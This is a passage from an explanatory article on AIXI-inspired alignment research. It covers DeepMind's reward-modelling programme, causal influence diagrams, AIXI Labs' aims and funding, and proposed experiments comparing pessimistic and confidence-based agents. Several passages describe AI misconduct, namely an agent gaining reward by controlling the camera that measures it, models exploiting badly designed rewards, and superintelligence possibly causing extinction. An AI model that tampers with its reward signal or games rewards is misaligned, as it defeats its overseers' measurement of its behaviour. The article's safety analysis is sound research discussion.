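At DeepMind, Hutter's former students moved towards methods that researchers could use with neural networks. In 2018 Leike, Everitt, Legg and three colleagues proposed a research programme based on reward modelling. It built on the 2017 method of training agents on predicted human judgments. When a task is too hard for people to judge alone, other agents trained in the same way would help them.

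Leike and his colleagues made a practical case for building on deep learning, noting that people can fly to the Moon although physicists have not yet unified gravity with the other forces. Yudkowsky had used the Moon to argue the opposite, in a story about people who try to get there before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. The two sides disagreed about how basic the missing knowledge was. Leike's group thought developers could make agents useful and safe while deep questions remained open, but Yudkowsky thought the open questions included the equivalent of how to aim the rocket.

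Everitt kept more of the older approach. From 2019 he and others at DeepMind used causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the events they affect and the agent's goal as points joined by arrows. If arrows run from the agent's action to a camera reading, and from the reading to the agent's reward, the agent may gain by controlling the camera. A designer can look for a way to remove one of the arrows. Like the work on AIXI, this method analyzes what an agent would do if it chose optimally, but it doesn't need the Solomonoff prior or a list of every computable world.

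### The return of AIXI

Wyeth and Ebtekar returned to the full theory when they started AIXI Labs in 2026. Their first aim is to make a stronger scientific case that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They think this would be most useful if alignment is very hard, because ordinary research would then eventually justify a pause in AI development, and their work could justify one sooner.

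They also want to develop safer agents, starting from Cohen's work on pessimistic versions of AIXI, and persuade leading AI companies to adopt the methods. They think this could succeed only if alignment is fairly easy and there is somewhat more time. Even partial success might help them find new ways a safety method can fail. In the longer term, they hope to clarify basic concepts, much as MIRI once did, but they are more willing to publish than MIRI.

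AIXI Labs has a grant from the Alignment Project, a funding programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, calls for guarantees that apply to agents running on real hardware, rather than to theoretical stand-ins such as Solomonoff's predictor. It suggests looking for a preference for simple hypotheses that is computable in a reasonable time. To meet the agenda, AIXI Labs will have to move from the ideal agent to real ones, and the evidence on approximation suggests that this will be difficult.

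Wyeth also writes that his earlier view of the limits of language models did not predict events well, and that he now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon. As a result, he is putting more effort into direct safety work and less into theory that merely interests him.

One reader of the announcement worried that discoveries about AIXI could make AI more capable, and that an agent built to care only about reward would be dangerous if it worked. AIXI Labs replied that it will not encourage anyone to train language models to be more like AIXI, but conceded that the concern has some basis. Some would argue that people who had studied AIXI or related theory played important roles at the companies now scaling up AI, and a startup called Q Labs wants to build AIXI.

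According to MIRI, DeepMind's founders listed the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI. This suggests that the theory encouraged some people to start, which is different from explaining how to build AGI.

AIXI Labs argues that engineers usually develop capabilities before anyone can explain them, and that there is probably too little time left for its publications to speed up that development. MIRI had also thought this risk would be smaller if advanced AI was close. But having little time also limits the benefits of the research, since AIXI Labs expects its safety methods to need more time.

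### Evidence that would show the method pays

AIXI Labs says its case should rest on experimental results that would have been surprising beforehand. In a good test, researchers would use the theory to make a prediction about language model agents that machine learning specialists do not already expect, and publish it before running the experiment. Another finding that models exploit badly designed rewards would not be enough, because people already expect that without AIXI.

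Safety methods should be compared with simpler alternatives. Researchers could build a pessimistic language model agent that follows Cohen and Hutter's approach and asks for help when a plausible hypothesis predicts disaster. They could compare it with an agent that asks when its confidence is low. Suppose each asks for help on 100 of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks and completes the same number. If the pessimistic agent causes serious damage twice and the other ten times, and the difference holds up in further tests, the theory has led to something useful. If they do equally well, the confidence rule is the better choice because it is simpler.

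Even a clear success for the theory would not show that it was the best use of researchers' time. A funder could test this by giving a second team the same budget and problem, but having it start from current models instead of an ideal agent.
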